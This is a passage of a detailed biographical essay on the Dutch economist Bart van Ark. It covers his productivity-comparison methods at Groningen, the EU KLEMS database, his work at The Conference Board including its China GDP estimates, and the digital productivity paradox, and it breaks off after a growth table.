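# Bart van Ark: a career in productivity research, from Groningen to The Productivity Institute

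## Training in Groningen and London, 1981–1993: comparing factories across countries

Bart van Ark (born 1960) is a Dutch economist who compares how productively countries use their labour and capital. He trained at the University of Groningen and taught there from 1990. He helped found the university's Growth and Development Centre (GGDC) in 1992 and later directed it until 2008. From 2008 to 2020 he was chief economist of The Conference Board, a business research organisation in New York. In September 2020 he became the first managing director of The Productivity Institute, a UK-wide research organisation based in Manchester. Jun Du succeeded him on 1 August 2026.

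Labour productivity, the measure van Ark has used most, is output per hour worked, or per worker where data on hours are unavailable. It rises when workers get more machines as well as when they make better use of the machines they have. Economists therefore also calculate total factor productivity, the part of output growth that measured growth in labour and capital does not explain. When they compare two countries at one date, they define it as output relative to combined labour and capital. Such comparisons also require a rate for converting guilders or yen into dollars. A purchasing power parity is a conversion rate based on what money buys in each country, not on the market exchange rate. Much of van Ark's early research concerned which rate to use.

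### A student of Angus Maddison

Van Ark started his first research job in 1981, the year he received his bachelor's degree, according to his *Short Curriculum Vitae*. Until 1985 he was an assistant on a Groningen project about long-term agricultural growth in developed and developing countries. He received a master's degree in agricultural and development economics, with distinction, in 1985 and a second master's, in economics, in 1986, and then began doctoral research. From 1988 to 1990 he was a research officer at the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR) in London. He returned to Groningen as a lecturer and received his doctorate in April 1993. Angus Maddison supervised his doctorate, according to the University of Groningen's *Bart van Ark appointed honorary professor*.

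Maddison (1926–2010), born in Newcastle, had worked since 1953 at what became the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in Paris, and he held his Groningen chair from 1978 to 1997. In *Confessions of a Chiffrephile*, Maddison (1994) traced his interest in economics to his childhood in Newcastle, where two of his uncles and many of the neighbours had no work. "Chiffrephile" was his own word for a lover of numbers. According to an obituary quoted in Reason's *R.I.P. Angus Maddison*, he wanted to explain why some countries grew faster or became richer than others. To do so, he compiled comparable figures for many countries over very long periods. In *World Economic Performance*, Prados de la Escosura (2014) credits him with changing how economic historians approach long-run growth; in the early 1980s, most still studied industrialisation sector by sector.

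Van Ark borrowed the coinage "chiffrephile" for the title of his memoir of his teacher, Angus Maddison, *Memories of the Life of a Chiffrephile*, which is listed in the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Angus Maddison 1926*. Maddison's greater influence was on his research. Like Maddison, van Ark studied how countries catch up and fall behind, and measured levels of productivity as well as rates of growth, but he did so for single industries. In 1989 the two published a comparison of manufacturing in Brazil, Mexico and the United States as part of International Comparisons of Output and Productivity (ICOP), a Groningen project begun in 1983.

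### From a factory census to a productivity level

ICOP researchers used the industry-of-origin approach, which compares countries by what each industry produces, converted using producers' prices, rather than by what people spend. Early users of the approach counted output in tons and litres. Van Ark and Pilat (1993) explain in *Productivity Levels in Germany, Japan, and the United States* that counting became harder as the number of product varieties grew, and that the alternative was to take the money value of output and find a proper conversion rate for each industry.

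The data come from censuses of production, in which governments collect from factories the quantity and sales value of what they make. The researcher first looks for products whose descriptions in two countries' censuses are close enough to match. This can be difficult because the censuses may use different units, such as cubic metres of bricks in one and tons in the other. Dividing a product's sales value by its quantity gives its unit value, which is in effect the average price at the factory gate. The unit value ratio is one country's unit value for a product divided by the other country's.

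The next task is to get from single products to an industry. In his thesis, van Ark (1993), in *International comparisons of output and productivity*, weighted the products by quantity, once with each country's quantities:

Ratio at own weights = Σ(Pₓ × Qₓ) ÷ Σ(Pᵤ × Qₓ)

Ratio at US weights = Σ(Pₓ × Qᵤ) ÷ Σ(Pᵤ × Qᵤ)

P is the unit value and Q the quantity of each matched product; x is the country under study and u the United States. The two results differ because a country tends to make a lot of what it makes cheaply. For Indian manufacturing in 1975, van Ark found 6.70 rupees to the dollar at Indian weights and 12.77 at American weights. He mostly used the geometric average of the two, here 9.25. He then combined industries into sixteen branches, and branches into manufacturing as a whole, weighting each by its value added (its output minus the materials, energy and contract work it buys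 in). Where he had matched less than a quarter of an industry's sales, he applied the average ratio for its branch.

The last step is to convert each industry's value added to a common currency and divide it by the hours worked. An invented example shows how much the conversion matters. Suppose steel costs 900 guilders a tonne in one country and 300 dollars a tonne in the United States, so that the unit value ratio is 3. Steelworkers in the first country produce 60 guilders' worth of output an hour, which converts to 20 dollars, or 80% of an American level of 25 dollars. If the market exchange rate is 2 guilders to the dollar, the same 60 guilders convert to 30 dollars, and the less productive industry appears 20% more productive than the American one.

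Converting output at the exchange rate assumes that every product has the same price in both countries. In fact, prices differ because of trade barriers and costs, and capital movements and speculation move the rate for reasons unrelated to factories. In 1987 a dollar bought 1.80 German marks, while van Ark and Pilat's ratio for manufacturing was 2.21 marks to the dollar. With this ratio, they put German output per hour at 82% of the American level; at the exchange rate it would have been about 101%.

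Statisticians already had purchasing power parities for the economy as a whole, compiled from the prices that households, investors and governments pay. These parities suit comparisons of national income but not of factory output. They cover imports but not exports, include shop and transport margins and sales taxes, and omit the intermediate goods that factories sell to one another. They also cover services, which are cheap in poor countries. For India, the expenditure parity for 1975 was 2.82 rupees to the dollar, which would make factory output look more than three times as large as it does at van Ark's rate of 9.25.

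### Ten countries, and a fifth of their output

The thesis covers manufacturing from 1950 to 1990 in Brazil, France, Germany, India, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Van Ark compared the countries in pairs for a benchmark year of 1975, 1984 or 1987, with the United States or the United Kingdom as the base. Matching products between countries was laborious. Each pair yielded between 102 and 277 unit value ratios, and the matched products made up little more than 20% of sales on average. Coverage was worst in machinery and transport equipment.

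The results therefore depend on whether the matched fifth is representative of the rest. Van Ark tested this on five of the pairs. Removing the ratios furthest from the mean did not change the averages by a statistically significant amount. Replacing his stepwise weighting with a direct weighting by product quantities changed the result by about 13% for India against the United States and by much less for Germany. Consumer goods made up about three-quarters of the sample, which could have biased the results, but only investment goods had an average ratio significantly different from the whole, and only in the German and Indian comparisons with the United States. He concluded that the ratios were robust for branches and for manufacturing as a whole, but that anyone studying a single industry would have to check them case by case.

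Quality is the harder problem, because a unit value is an average over everything a census puts under one heading, which may be all passenger cars, large and small. Van Ark sorted cars into size classes by engine capacity and used the retail prices of typical models to estimate a factory price for each class. This raised the ratio of Indian to American car prices by 29% and the ratio of British to American prices by 18%. He made no such correction for other products. He reasoned that matched goods tend to be the plainer ones, so his figures were more likely to understate the gap between a strong and a weak country than to overstate it.

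Using value added raised another difficulty. Strictly, it requires separate price ratios for an industry's output and its inputs, a procedure known as double deflation. Van Ark tried this for the Netherlands and Britain in 1984. For the paper industry he got 1.18 guilders to the pound at Dutch weights and minus 1.08 at British weights, but a negative price ratio has no meaning. When inputs make up most of the value of output, small errors in either set of prices cause large errors in the result. He therefore applied the output ratio to value added, accepting the assumption that the ratio for inputs was the same.

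*Prices, Quantities, and Productivity in Industry* (van Ark, Monnikhof and Timmer, 1999) presents the wider ICOP results, with productivity levels for 23 countries. Output per hour in French manufacturing rose from 73% of the American level in 1970 to 90% in 1980, then fell to 84% in 1987. Dutch manufacturing output in 1987 was 83% of the American level per worker but 105% per hour, because Dutch employees worked shorter hours. Britain's relative position, unlike France's, improved in the 1980s. Van Ark (1990) confirmed this improvement and the overall lead of the United States in *Comparative Levels of Manufacturing Productivity in Postwar Europe*.

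### Skills in matched plants

At the NIESR, van Ark also took part in research that compared matched plants, factories in different countries that make similar goods, to find out how much workforce training matters. *Bart van Ark*, a list of his publications (van Ark, 2025), includes a 1992 study with Geoff Mason and S. J. Prais of vocational education and productivity in the Netherlands and Britain. He later studied engineering in the same two countries with Mason, and food processing in four European countries with Mason and Karin Wagner.

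Van Ark and Pilat concluded from the institute's work that apprenticeships, technical colleges and vocational certificates explain more of the productivity differences in manufacturing than years of general schooling do. This matters most for Germany, where about 29% of manufacturing employees had no vocational qualification in 1987, compared with 67% in the United States, though American statistics separate vocational from general schooling only crudely.

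### Germany, Japan and the United States

In 1992–93 van Ark was a fellow of the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, in Washington, where he worked on a study of manufacturing productivity. The institute checked the Groningen ratios for nine industries, from beer to computers, for differences in quality and product mix. It substantially changed the ratios for computers, machine tools and motor vehicles but found no clear evidence of a systematic bias.

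Van Ark's paper with Dirk Pilat, a Groningen colleague, appeared in the *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity* in the same year as his thesis. They matched 271 products between Germany and the United States and 190 between Japan and the United States, covering about 24% and 19% of sales respectively. They estimated that value added per hour in 1987 was 82% of the American level in Germany and 67.5% in Japan. Value added per worker was higher in Japan than in Germany, because the average Japanese employee worked 2,161 hours that year and the average German 1,630.

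They then extended the 1987 levels to earlier and later years using each country's own growth statistics. German manufacturing productivity rose from 39% of the American level in 1950 to 96% in 1979, then fell to 86% by 1990 as American productivity growth recovered and German growth slowed. Japan rose from 17% in 1955 to 63% in 1979 and 78% in 1990. By 1990 Japanese output per hour was 14% above the American level in machinery and equipment, but only 37% of that level in food, drink and tobacco. Many people at the time believed that Japan had overtaken the United States in manufacturing generally, but by these figures it had done so only in machinery and equipment.

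To explain the gaps, van Ark and Pilat used what they called level accounting. It resembles growth accounting, the method that splits output growth into the contributions of labour, capital and total factor productivity, but it splits a gap between two countries instead. For capital the formula is:

ln(Aₓ/Aᵤ) = ln(labour productivity of x ÷ that of u) − (1 − α) × ln(capital per unit of labour in x ÷ that in u)

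A is total factor productivity and α is labour's share of income, averaged over the two countries. The official capital statistics were of little use because they were based on machine lifetimes of eleven years in Japan and nineteen in the United States. Van Ark and Pilat recalculated the capital stocks using the same lifetimes for all three countries. To measure skills, they weighted levels of education by relative wages, after cutting the wage differences by 40% to allow for ability and social background.

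| Output relative to the United States in 1987 (US = 100) | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Per hour worked, before adjustment | 82.2 | 67.5 |
| After allowing for capital | 82.5 | 75.8 |
| After allowing for capital and skills | 83.4 | 77.1 |
| After allowing for industry mix only | 78.9 | 70.1 |
| After allowing for plant size only | not calculated | 79.2 |

The adjustments explain almost none of Germany's productivity gap. Adjusting for industry mix widens the gap, because German workers were concentrated in branches with high productivity, which raised the German average. For Japan, capital accounts for about eight points of a 32-point gap, and small plants for about twelve. These effects overlap, because larger plants also have more capital per worker, so they cannot be added together. Capital had mattered more in the past. Japanese factories had a fifth as much capital per worker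 as American ones in 1955, and 87% as much by 1990. Van Ark and Pilat attributed the rest of the gaps to broader influences they had not measured, such as regulation, bargaining between employers and workers, and exposure to international competition.

The economists who discussed the paper at Brookings criticized its method. Dale Jorgenson, whose own measurements with Masahiro Kuroda started from total output, called the reliance on value added obsolete. He pointed to the Japanese food industry, where van Ark and Pilat had made an exception and adjusted for the high price of farm products. The adjustment raised the industry's value added from 23% to 31% of the American level, which hardly supports the assumption that input prices can be ignored elsewhere. He agreed that factory prices were the right ones in principle, but thought this advantage was lost because the matched products covered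 less than a quarter of output. Frank Lichtenberg cited his own earlier research, in which official producer price indexes had proved far more reliable than census unit values. Both objected to the 40% cut in the wage differences.

These objections are serious for the figures on single branches, as the size of the error in the food industry shows, but less so for the broad picture. Lichtenberg thought the main findings "basically correct", and Jorgenson, despite his criticism, accepted that both Germany and Japan trailed the United States. Jorgenson wanted a set of accounts that recorded every industry's purchases from other industries alongside its labour and capital. He and Kuroda had built one for Japan and the United States, and he warned that adding Germany would raise many further problems.

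## Building productivity databases at Groningen, 1992–2008: why Europe fell behind the United States

The industry accounts that Jorgenson had wanted in 1993 did not exist for most of Europe, and van Ark spent much of the next fifteen years helping to build them. The result was EU KLEMS, a database of growth and productivity by industry in European countries, named after five inputs to production: capital (K), labour (L), energy (E), materials (M) and services (S). When it appeared in March 2007, economists had been trying for several years to explain why Europe had begun to fall behind the United States in the mid-1990s after decades of catching up.

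### Free data from Groningen

Van Ark did this work at the GGDC, which he founded in 1992 with Maddison, Rainer Fremdling and Eddy Szirmai, according to the University of Groningen's *25 years of telling the story of the world economy through data* (2018). ICOP became one of its projects. The centre puts its data online for anyone to use and documents the sources and methods. Its best-known series now include Maddison's historical estimates, the Penn World Table and the World Input-Output Database. The Penn World Table, which the centre has produced with the American economist Robert Feenstra since 2013, compares income, capital and productivity across countries. The World Input-Output Database traces what industries in one country buy from industries in others.

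Free access allowed other organisations to build on this work. According to *Impact Case*, the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's own account of its influence, the OECD and the World Trade Organization based a database of international trade on Groningen's input-output methods, and the Asian Development Bank added more developing economies to the tables. *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) also took its basic figures on output and computers per hour worked from Groningen, although it offered a different explanation of Europe's slowdown from van Ark's.

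Van Ark became an associate professor and began consulting for The Conference Board in 1997, and he became a full professor in 2000. His chair was in the economics of productivity and technology policy until 2004, when its title changed to economic development, technological change and growth. His curriculum vitae lists him as the centre's executive secretary until 2002 and its director from then until 2008. From 2004 to 2009 he and Stephan Klasen were managing editors of the *Review of Income and Wealth*, which had published his 1989 paper with Maddison. He also chaired an advisory committee on macroeconomic statistics at the Dutch statistical office.

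### How growth accounting works

Growth accounting applies to one country at two dates the reasoning that van Ark and Pilat had applied to pairs of countries in 1993:

Growth of output per hour = (capital's share × growth of capital per hour) + (labour's share × growth of labour quality) + growth of total factor productivity

The shares are the fractions of income that go to the owners of capital and to workers, and they add up to one. Suppose they are 1/3 and 2/3, and that in a year capital per hour rises by 3%, labour quality by 0.3% and output per hour by 2%. Capital then contributes 1 percentage point (1/3 × 3) and labour quality 0.2 points (2/3 × 0.3), which leaves 0.8 points for total factor productivity.

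Income shares can serve as weights only if markets are competitive, firms use their inputs fully, and doubling every input doubles output. In competitive markets, firms pay for each input what it adds to output, so an input that earns a third of income accounts for a third of the effect when all inputs grow at the same rate. Timmer, O'Mahony and van Ark (2007), in *EU KLEMS Growth and Productivity Accounts*, warn that total factor productivity includes not only new technology but also changes in efficiency, profit margins and economies of scale, and any errors in measuring inputs and output.

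To measure labour quality, they sorted hours worked into 18 groups by education, age and sex, and weighted each group by its share of total pay. When work shifts from low-paid to high-paid groups, labour input grows faster than the number of hours, and the difference counts as a rise in quality. This method assumes that pay reflects what people produce.

Separating out ICT capital (computers, software and telecommunications equipment) takes more steps. The researchers split each industry's investment into seven types of asset, three of them ICT. They then removed price changes, which is difficult for computers because a machine at an unchanged price may be far more powerful than last year's. Some statistical offices adjusted for this and others did not, so a country could appear to invest less in ICT because of how its statisticians measured prices. Where the official adjustment was inadequate,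 the researchers applied a common correction. Finally, they added up past investment, less depreciation, to get the stock of each asset.

Finally, they weighted the stocks by what each asset costs to use for a year. Firms typically scrap computers after five or six years, and new ones keep getting cheaper, so a year's use costs 50% to 60% of the purchase price. Buildings last for decades, so a year's use costs less than 10%. A euro's worth of computers therefore counts more than five times as much as a euro's worth of buildings.

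In the invented example, suppose ICT earns a tenth of all capital income. ICT capital per hour grows by 12% and other capital per hour by 2%, which gives the 3% average. ICT then accounts for 0.4 of the 1 percentage point that capital contributes, although it is a small part of the capital stock.

### What EU KLEMS made comparable

Few European countries had published the industry-level figures needed for such a calculation. Researchers usually used an OECD database instead, which gave total hours and total capital stock for each industry and so counted an hour of unskilled work the same as an hour of an engineer's work. One earlier study, led by Robert Inklaar at Groningen, had produced fuller industry accounts, but for only four European countries.

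The European Commission financed EU KLEMS from its research budget. Van Ark led the project from 2004 to 2008, according to his curriculum vitae, but the University of Groningen says that it began in 2003 and that the consortium had 18 research institutes. National statistical offices supplied most of the data. The consortium standardised the industry classifications, price concepts, worker types and depreciation rates, and filled gaps with data from labour force surveys, earnings surveys and social-security records.

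The first release covered the 25 countries that belonged to the EU in 2004, plus Japan and the United States. The series generally began in 1970 for the fifteen older members and the United States, and in 1995 for the ten newer members. Some data covered up to 71 industries, while the full growth accounts covered at least 31. The accounts also recorded what each industry bought from others, as Jorgenson had urged. This matters when firms outsource work, because a factory that hires a cleaning company employs fewer people but has not necessarily become more efficient.

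Van Ark's main partner outside Groningen was Mary O'Mahony of the University of Birmingham and the NIESR, whose work included the skills data. *ICT, Labour Services and Productivity in the EU and US* (O'Mahony, 2008) presented results on how computers and labour quality contributed to growth. Marcel Timmer, who had joined van Ark's group as a postdoctoral researcher in 1998, was lead author of the overview that accompanied the release and later directed the GGDC.

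Van Ark and Jakob de Haan had jointly supervised Inklaar's doctorate. Inklaar and Timmer built a companion to the growth accounts that compares productivity levels in 30 countries. *GGDC Productivity Level Database* returned to double deflation, which van Ark had set aside in his thesis, and published estimates with and without it. Levels help in interpreting growth rates, since an industry that starts far behind can grow fast by copying the leader.

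The new data were soon in use. Koszerek, Havik and colleagues (2007) called the project a "unique collective effort" in *An overview of the EU KLEMS Growth and Productivity Accounts*, though they worked for the Commission, which had paid for it. The Economist (2007), which was less close to the project, thought the database and its accompanying report gave the fullest picture so far of where Europe had missed out.

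### Where Europe lost ground

Van Ark later calculated that output per hour in the euro area rose from 85% of the American level in 1980 to more than 95% in 1995. Timmer and colleagues found that growth in output per hour in the fifteen older EU members then slowed, from 2.4% a year in 1980–1995 to 1.4% in 1995–2004. American growth rose from an average of 1.3% a year in 1970–1995 to 2.4% after 1995. Japan's growth slowed even more sharply than Europe's but was still 1.8% a year.

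Part of the European slowdown in productivity growth coincided with a rise in employment. Total output in the fifteen countries grew by 2.2% a year both before and after 1995, so hours worked grew faster as productivity growth slowed. Spain combined slow productivity growth with a rapid increase in work. Italy's productivity also grew slowly, but with less extra employment to offset it. Finland and Sweden did much better, which suggests that the problem was not common to all of Europe.

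Computers were a natural first explanation because American productivity had accelerated just as firms were buying them in large numbers. Van Ark had been working on the question well before EU KLEMS. He wrote a 2003 paper with Inklaar and Robert McGuckin of The Conference Board on ICT and productivity on the two continents, subtitled "Where do the differences come from?". In the same year he and O'Mahony completed an industry study for the Commission. Bloom and colleagues point out that van Ark and O'Mahony applied the same adjustments for computer prices and software to Europe and the United States and still found a difference in productivity growth. Differences in official statistics therefore did not fully explain the gap.

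EU KLEMS let researchers compare Europe and the United States industry by industry. Europe's largest shortfall was in market services, chiefly distribution, finance and business services, which use computers but do not make them. These services added 1.3 percentage points a year to American productivity growth after 1995 and much less to Europe's. European manufacturing still contributed substantially, and makers of ICT equipment did particularly well in Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

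van Ark, O'Mahony and Timmer (2008), in *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States*, the best-known paper to come out of the project, attributed the gap to a slower emergence of the "knowledge economy" in Europe. European firms gained less from investment in ICT, the industries that make ICT were a smaller part of the economy, and total factor productivity grew more slowly. The last of these lagged mainly in market services.

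The evidence about where Europe fell behind is stronger than the evidence about why. *Productivity and Economic Growth in Europe* (Timmer, Inklaar and colleagues, 2011), a later summary of the research, defined the "knowledge economy" to include labour quality, ICT capital and total factor productivity, which is everything in the formula except ordinary capital such as buildings and vehicles. But total factor productivity is a residual, so counting it as knowledge assumes an explanation for the part of growth that the accounts leave unexplained.

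European Commission economists who used the same database broadly agreed about which industries accounted for the gap. Mc Morrow, Röger and Turrini (2008) traced most of the difference in total factor productivity growth to ICT manufacturing and a few American market services, above all retail and wholesale trade. The EU did considerably better than the United States in several network utilities.

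### Do American firms use computers better?

European firms could buy the same computers as American firms at broadly similar prices, but they gained less from them. One possible reason is that the United States is a better place to use computers, because of its larger market, lighter regulation or more educated workforce. Bloom and colleagues tested another explanation, that American firms are managed in a way that suits computers. If so, American-owned businesses should gain more from computers even in Europe.

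Their first evidence came from more than 11,000 British workplaces. Those owned by American multinationals got more output from their ICT than those owned by other multinationals, particularly in industries such as retail and wholesale, where productivity had accelerated in the United States. Workplaces also began to get more output from their ICT after American firms took them over, but not after other multinationals did. This makes it less likely that American firms had merely bought the best workplaces.

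The economists then matched data on computers and sales for 720 firms in seven European countries with a survey of management. Interviewers asked managers open questions about how they hired, rewarded, promoted and dismissed people, and didn't tell them their answers were being scored. The economists estimated that having 10% more computers per worker was associated with about 1.2% higher sales per worker in domestic firms and 2.9% higher in American-owned ones. After they accounted for how firms managed people, more than half of the American advantage disappeared and the rest was no longer statistically significant.

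The management gap existed long before 1995. Bloom and colleagues argue that it began to matter more when computer prices started falling faster and firms bought many more of them. They roughly estimate that management explains about half of the difference in productivity growth between the United States and Europe in the following decade.

That estimate is much less secure than the finding about American-owned firms. The survey measured each firm's management only once, and when the economists compared each firm with itself over time, the link between management and the return on computers weakened but did not disappear. They also left out finance, whose measured gains looked doubtful after the financial crisis. The same doubt applies to the part of the American lead in EU KLEMS that came from finance.

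The two accounts are partly compatible. Growth accounting shows in which industries and through which inputs productivity growth differed. If a firm reorganises its staff around a new computer system and produces more as a result, measured total factor productivity rises, but the accounts don't identify the reorganisation as the cause. Bloom and colleagues studied individual firms and found that management was a plausible cause in the same industries that the Groningen figures had identified. Regulation may still matter, partly through its effect on management, since countries with more flexible labour markets scored higher in the survey.

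### Newer data and a dispute about prices

Using later data, Fernald and Inklaar (2020) confirmed that European economies stopped converging on the American level of total factor productivity after the mid-1990s, and that some began to diverge from it. In February 2026, however, Ackerman questioned the whole story of European decline in *Europe's productivity keeps outpacing the US*. The American economist Paul Krugman took up the argument in *Challenging the Narrative of European Decline*. He showed that the euro area's output per head has fallen behind the American level at constant prices, but has gained on it at each year's purchasing power parities.

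Both results can be arithmetically correct. If a country makes twice as many computers while their price falls by half, its computer output doubles at constant prices but does not change at each year's own prices. The United States makes more of the products whose prices fall fastest, so the choice of prices affects it more.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Garicano, in *The Mismeasurement of Europe's Productivity*, replied that only constant prices can measure growth. At constant prices, output per hour has grown by 0.85% a year in France and 1.93% in the United States over three decades. Converting each year's output at that year's purchasing power parity nearly eliminates the difference. Krugman does not deny that European productivity has grown more slowly, but he disputes that Europe has fallen behind in a sense that matters to the people who live there.

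Aghion and colleagues have the better argument on the question van Ark and his colleagues asked in 2008. EU KLEMS measures how fast industries increased the volume of their output, which a series that changes its prices every year cannot show. Krugman's figures are a reason for caution about inferring a relative decline in living standards from slower productivity growth, because Europeans also benefit when American computers become cheaper.

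Data from a newer version of the database, EUKLEMS & INTANProd, point more to technology and less to services in general. According to Outsample's *Europe's Productivity Debate Needs Better Data*, American output grew by about 2% a year from 2000 to 2019. Electronics manufacturing and information and communication services contributed 0.6 percentage points of this, and without them American growth was about the same as the Netherlands'. Italy's growth was weak even outside technology. Output growth also depends on hours worked, so these figures do not directly contradict the findings for 1995–2004.

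Outsample also attributes more of the American lead in output per hour to ICT and intangible capital (software, research, design, training and organisation) and less to total factor productivity. Some of this change arises because the newer database counts spending on training and organisation as investment, and so credits to capital some of the growth that the 2007 accounts would have included in total factor productivity.

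### Maddison's figures after Maddison

Researchers in Groningen were familiar with the conflict between price comparisons across countries and price changes over time. Van Ark and Pilat had used national growth rates to extend their 1987 productivity levels to other years, which gives different results from a new comparison whenever the two kinds of price data disagree. Maddison based his estimates on a single set of purchasing power parities, for 1990, and extended them over centuries in the same way.

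Shortly before he died in 2010, Maddison discussed with colleagues how others might continue his work. Van Ark, Debin Ma, Leandro Prados de la Escosura and Jan Luiten van Zanden formed the working party of the Maddison Project, which set out to produce new estimates of population and income from Roman times to the present. In their founding note, they named the inconsistency between purchasing power parities and growth rates as the fundamental methodological problem. New parities for 2005 had greatly changed the estimates for China, India and Indonesia, and so the history of the world economy. They proposed using the adjusted version of these parities already in the Total Economy Database, a set of national figures that had moved from Groningen to The Conference Board.

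Jutta Bolt, who had just completed a doctorate on African growth under van Ark and Robert Lensink, managed the project. According to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *About the GGDC*, she now leads the centre's research on historical development and Inklaar is its director. Another former doctoral student, Abdul Erumban, wrote his thesis on innovation, investment and capital measurement and was still publishing with van Ark in 2024.

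## The Conference Board, 1997–2020: economic indicators, forecasts and the digital productivity paradox

Van Ark worked for The Conference Board for 23 years, first as a consultant and from 2008 as its chief economist. Companies join it for its research and meetings, but its economic indicators also reach governments and financial markets. According to The Conference Board's *Historical Overview*, Magnus Alexander of General Electric and Frederick Fish, a former president of AT&T, founded it in 1916, after several years of violent labour conflict in the United States. They wanted businesses, which were secretive about even routine practices, to share what they knew. The organisation moved from Boston to New York in 1920. It is a non-profit and does not lobby.

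### From consultant to chief economist

Robert McGuckin, who had run the US Census Bureau's Center for Economic Studies, became director of economic research at The Conference Board in 1996. The Conference Board's *Dr. Robert H. McGuckin, III* credits him with *Performance*, an annual report comparing productivity and living standards across countries. Van Ark, who worked on the same subject, became consulting director for international economic research in 1997. The two men published together from 1999 to 2007, beginning with an article on why countries can rank differently on labour productivity and income per head.

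The Productivity Institute's *Bart van Ark Short Curriculum Vitae* lists him as interim executive director for economic research in 2007–08. He then succeeded Gail Fosler as chief economist, a post she had held since 1989; she had become president of The Conference Board. Van Ark and Fosler (2008) produced their only joint issue of *StraightTalk*, a monthly letter to executives, in June 2008, before he took it over. His Groningen chair became part-time in July.

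From 2009 to 2012 he also headed the whole research department, which covered human capital and corporate leadership as well as economics. He was both chief strategy officer and chief economist from 2013 to 2018. From 2011 to 2020 he represented The Conference Board on the board of directors of the National Bureau of Economic Research, the private organisation whose committee dates American recessions. Dana Peterson, an economist at Citi, succeeded him at The Conference Board on 14 September 2020.

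### Indicators and forecasts

The best-known series van Ark oversaw predated his appointment. The Conference Board started its consumer confidence index in 1967. The survey behind it asks households to rate current business conditions and jobs, and to say what they expect for business, jobs and their own income in six months. In the mid-1990s the organisation took over the leading economic index from the US Department of Commerce, the first time an American government agency had handed a major economic series to a private body.

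The leading index combines ten measures that tend to change direction before the economy does, including factory working hours, new claims for unemployment benefit, building permits, share prices and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Some fluctuate much more than others, so statisticians divide each measure's monthly change by the size of its usual fluctuations. If share prices typically move by 3% in a month and factory hours by 0.3%, a 3% rise in share prices counts as much as a 0.3% rise in factory hours. The statisticians then add up the adjusted changes to get the monthly change in the index.

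A sustained fall in the index is meant to warn of a recession several months ahead. It does not forecast how deep the recession will be, and it can give false alarms. For example, the index fell for most of 2022 and 2023, after van Ark had left, and no recession followed.

To study growth over several years, he used the methods he had brought from Groningen. The Total Economy Database began at Groningen in the early 1990s, became a joint project with The Conference Board later in the decade and moved to New York in 2007. It contains data on output, employment, hours and productivity for most of the world's economies. The Conference Board's economists used growth accounting to produce the organisation's annual forecast, the *Global Economic Outlook*. They projected labour, capital and total factor productivity for each country and added up their contributions to growth.

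Van Ark's first large test as a forecaster was the financial crisis. In October 2008 he and his colleagues predicted that the American economy would keep shrinking through the first half of 2009 (*Conference Board Economy to Contract Into 2009*). The recession had begun in December 2007 and ended in June 2009, so they were right about how much longer it would last. In May 2009 van Ark showed government statisticians a forecast that output would fall by 2.7% in 2009 and grow by 1.6% in 2010 (*Comments on "Measuring the Rapidly Changing Economy"*, 2009). The 2009 figure was almost exact, but the 2010 figure was about a percentage point too low.

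### How fast was China growing?

His most contested decision was to stop using China's official growth rates for gross domestic product (GDP), a country's total output. In its outlook for 2016, The Conference Board replaced them with estimates by Harry Wu of Hitotsubashi University in Tokyo, who had worked on Chinese statistics with Maddison. The Conference Board (2015) explained that the official figures had overstated growth by an average of 2.6 percentage points a year since 1978. It put growth in 2015 at 3.7%, when the government was reporting about 7%.

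According to this explanation, two-thirds of the overstatement came from misreporting. Local officials and firms had growth targets to meet, and the provinces' reported growth added up to more than the national figure. Statisticians in Beijing corrected for only part of the misreporting. The other third came from price statistics that understated inflation, so some price increases counted as extra output.

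Wu rebuilt industrial output from quantities, much as van Ark had built his productivity comparisons in the 1980s. He started with 165 series for commodities or groups of them, combined these into 83 industries and then into 25 branches, and weighted them with tables of what industries buy from one another. He assumed that the products he could not identify grew as fast as those he could. Industrial growth came out at 7% a year from 1977 to 2014, against an official 11.3%. The difference varied a great deal by period:

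| Growth of Chinese industrial output, % a year | Wu's estimate | Official figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2007 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| After 2007 | 4.8 | 9.8 |

For services such as banking, property, health and education, Wu estimated output growth by adding the growth in the number of workers to an assumed rise in output per worker of 1% a year until 1991 and 2% after that. The official accounts implied that output per worker rose by about 6% a year. In other East Asian economies it had risen by between 0 and 2%, so Wu's lower assumption is reasonable. But a series built this way cannot show whether Chinese services became more efficient, because it assumes the growth in output per worker.

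Counting commodities also misses improvements in quality. The Conference Board replied that this would have made its figures fall steadily further behind the official ones, and that it found no such trend after allowing for economic shocks. The table shows a large gap opening after 2007, but quality improves gradually, so a sudden break fits better with officials smoothing the figures through the financial crisis. Other critics, including Yukon Huang of the Carnegie Endowment, argued that the bigger error in Chinese statistics was understating household consumption. Correcting that error would change consumption's share of the economy but would not by itself raise the growth rate.

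An opinion piece in the Macau Daily Times, *The Conference Board's new China GDP figures suggest that 'hard landing' happened* (2016), argued that the figures were evidence of a slump that had already occurred. The Conference Board preferred the term "long soft fall" and dated the start of the slowdown to 2011. It expected growth to average 4.5% over the next five years and 3.7% in the 2020s. Its estimate for 2018 was 4.1%, according to Dawn, while analysts expected an official figure of about 6.5%.

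Nobody has a true figure to check these numbers against, and later research supports the direction of the correction more than its size. *Measurement Muddle*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study that put the overstatement at two percentage points a year between 2010 and 2016, well below the gap of more than three points that The Conference Board reported for 2015. The same study implied that total factor productivity had contributed even less to Chinese growth than the usual low estimates, and Wu had reached a similar conclusion. The correction also cut China's share of world output in 2015 from nearly 20% to 16.6% and lowered the estimated growth rate of the world economy.

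### The digital paradox of 2016

Growth had slowed in Europe and the United States even though technology seemed to be speeding up. Businesses were spending heavily on smartphones, data analysis and cloud computing (renting computing power over the internet). *The Productivity Paradox of the New Digital Economy* (van Ark, 2016) examined why this spending had produced no visible gain in the United States, Germany or the United Kingdom.

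He first ranked industries by their spending on ICT equipment and services relative to output, and found that the top half accounted for most of the slowdown in productivity growth after 2007. The table shows his shares alongside growth rates for the whole economy from *Is Europe's Productivity Glass Half Full or Half Empty* (van Ark, de Vries and Jäger, 2018).

| | United States | Germany | United Kingdom |
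|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour, 2000–2007, % a year | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Growth of output per hour, 2008–2015, % a year | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
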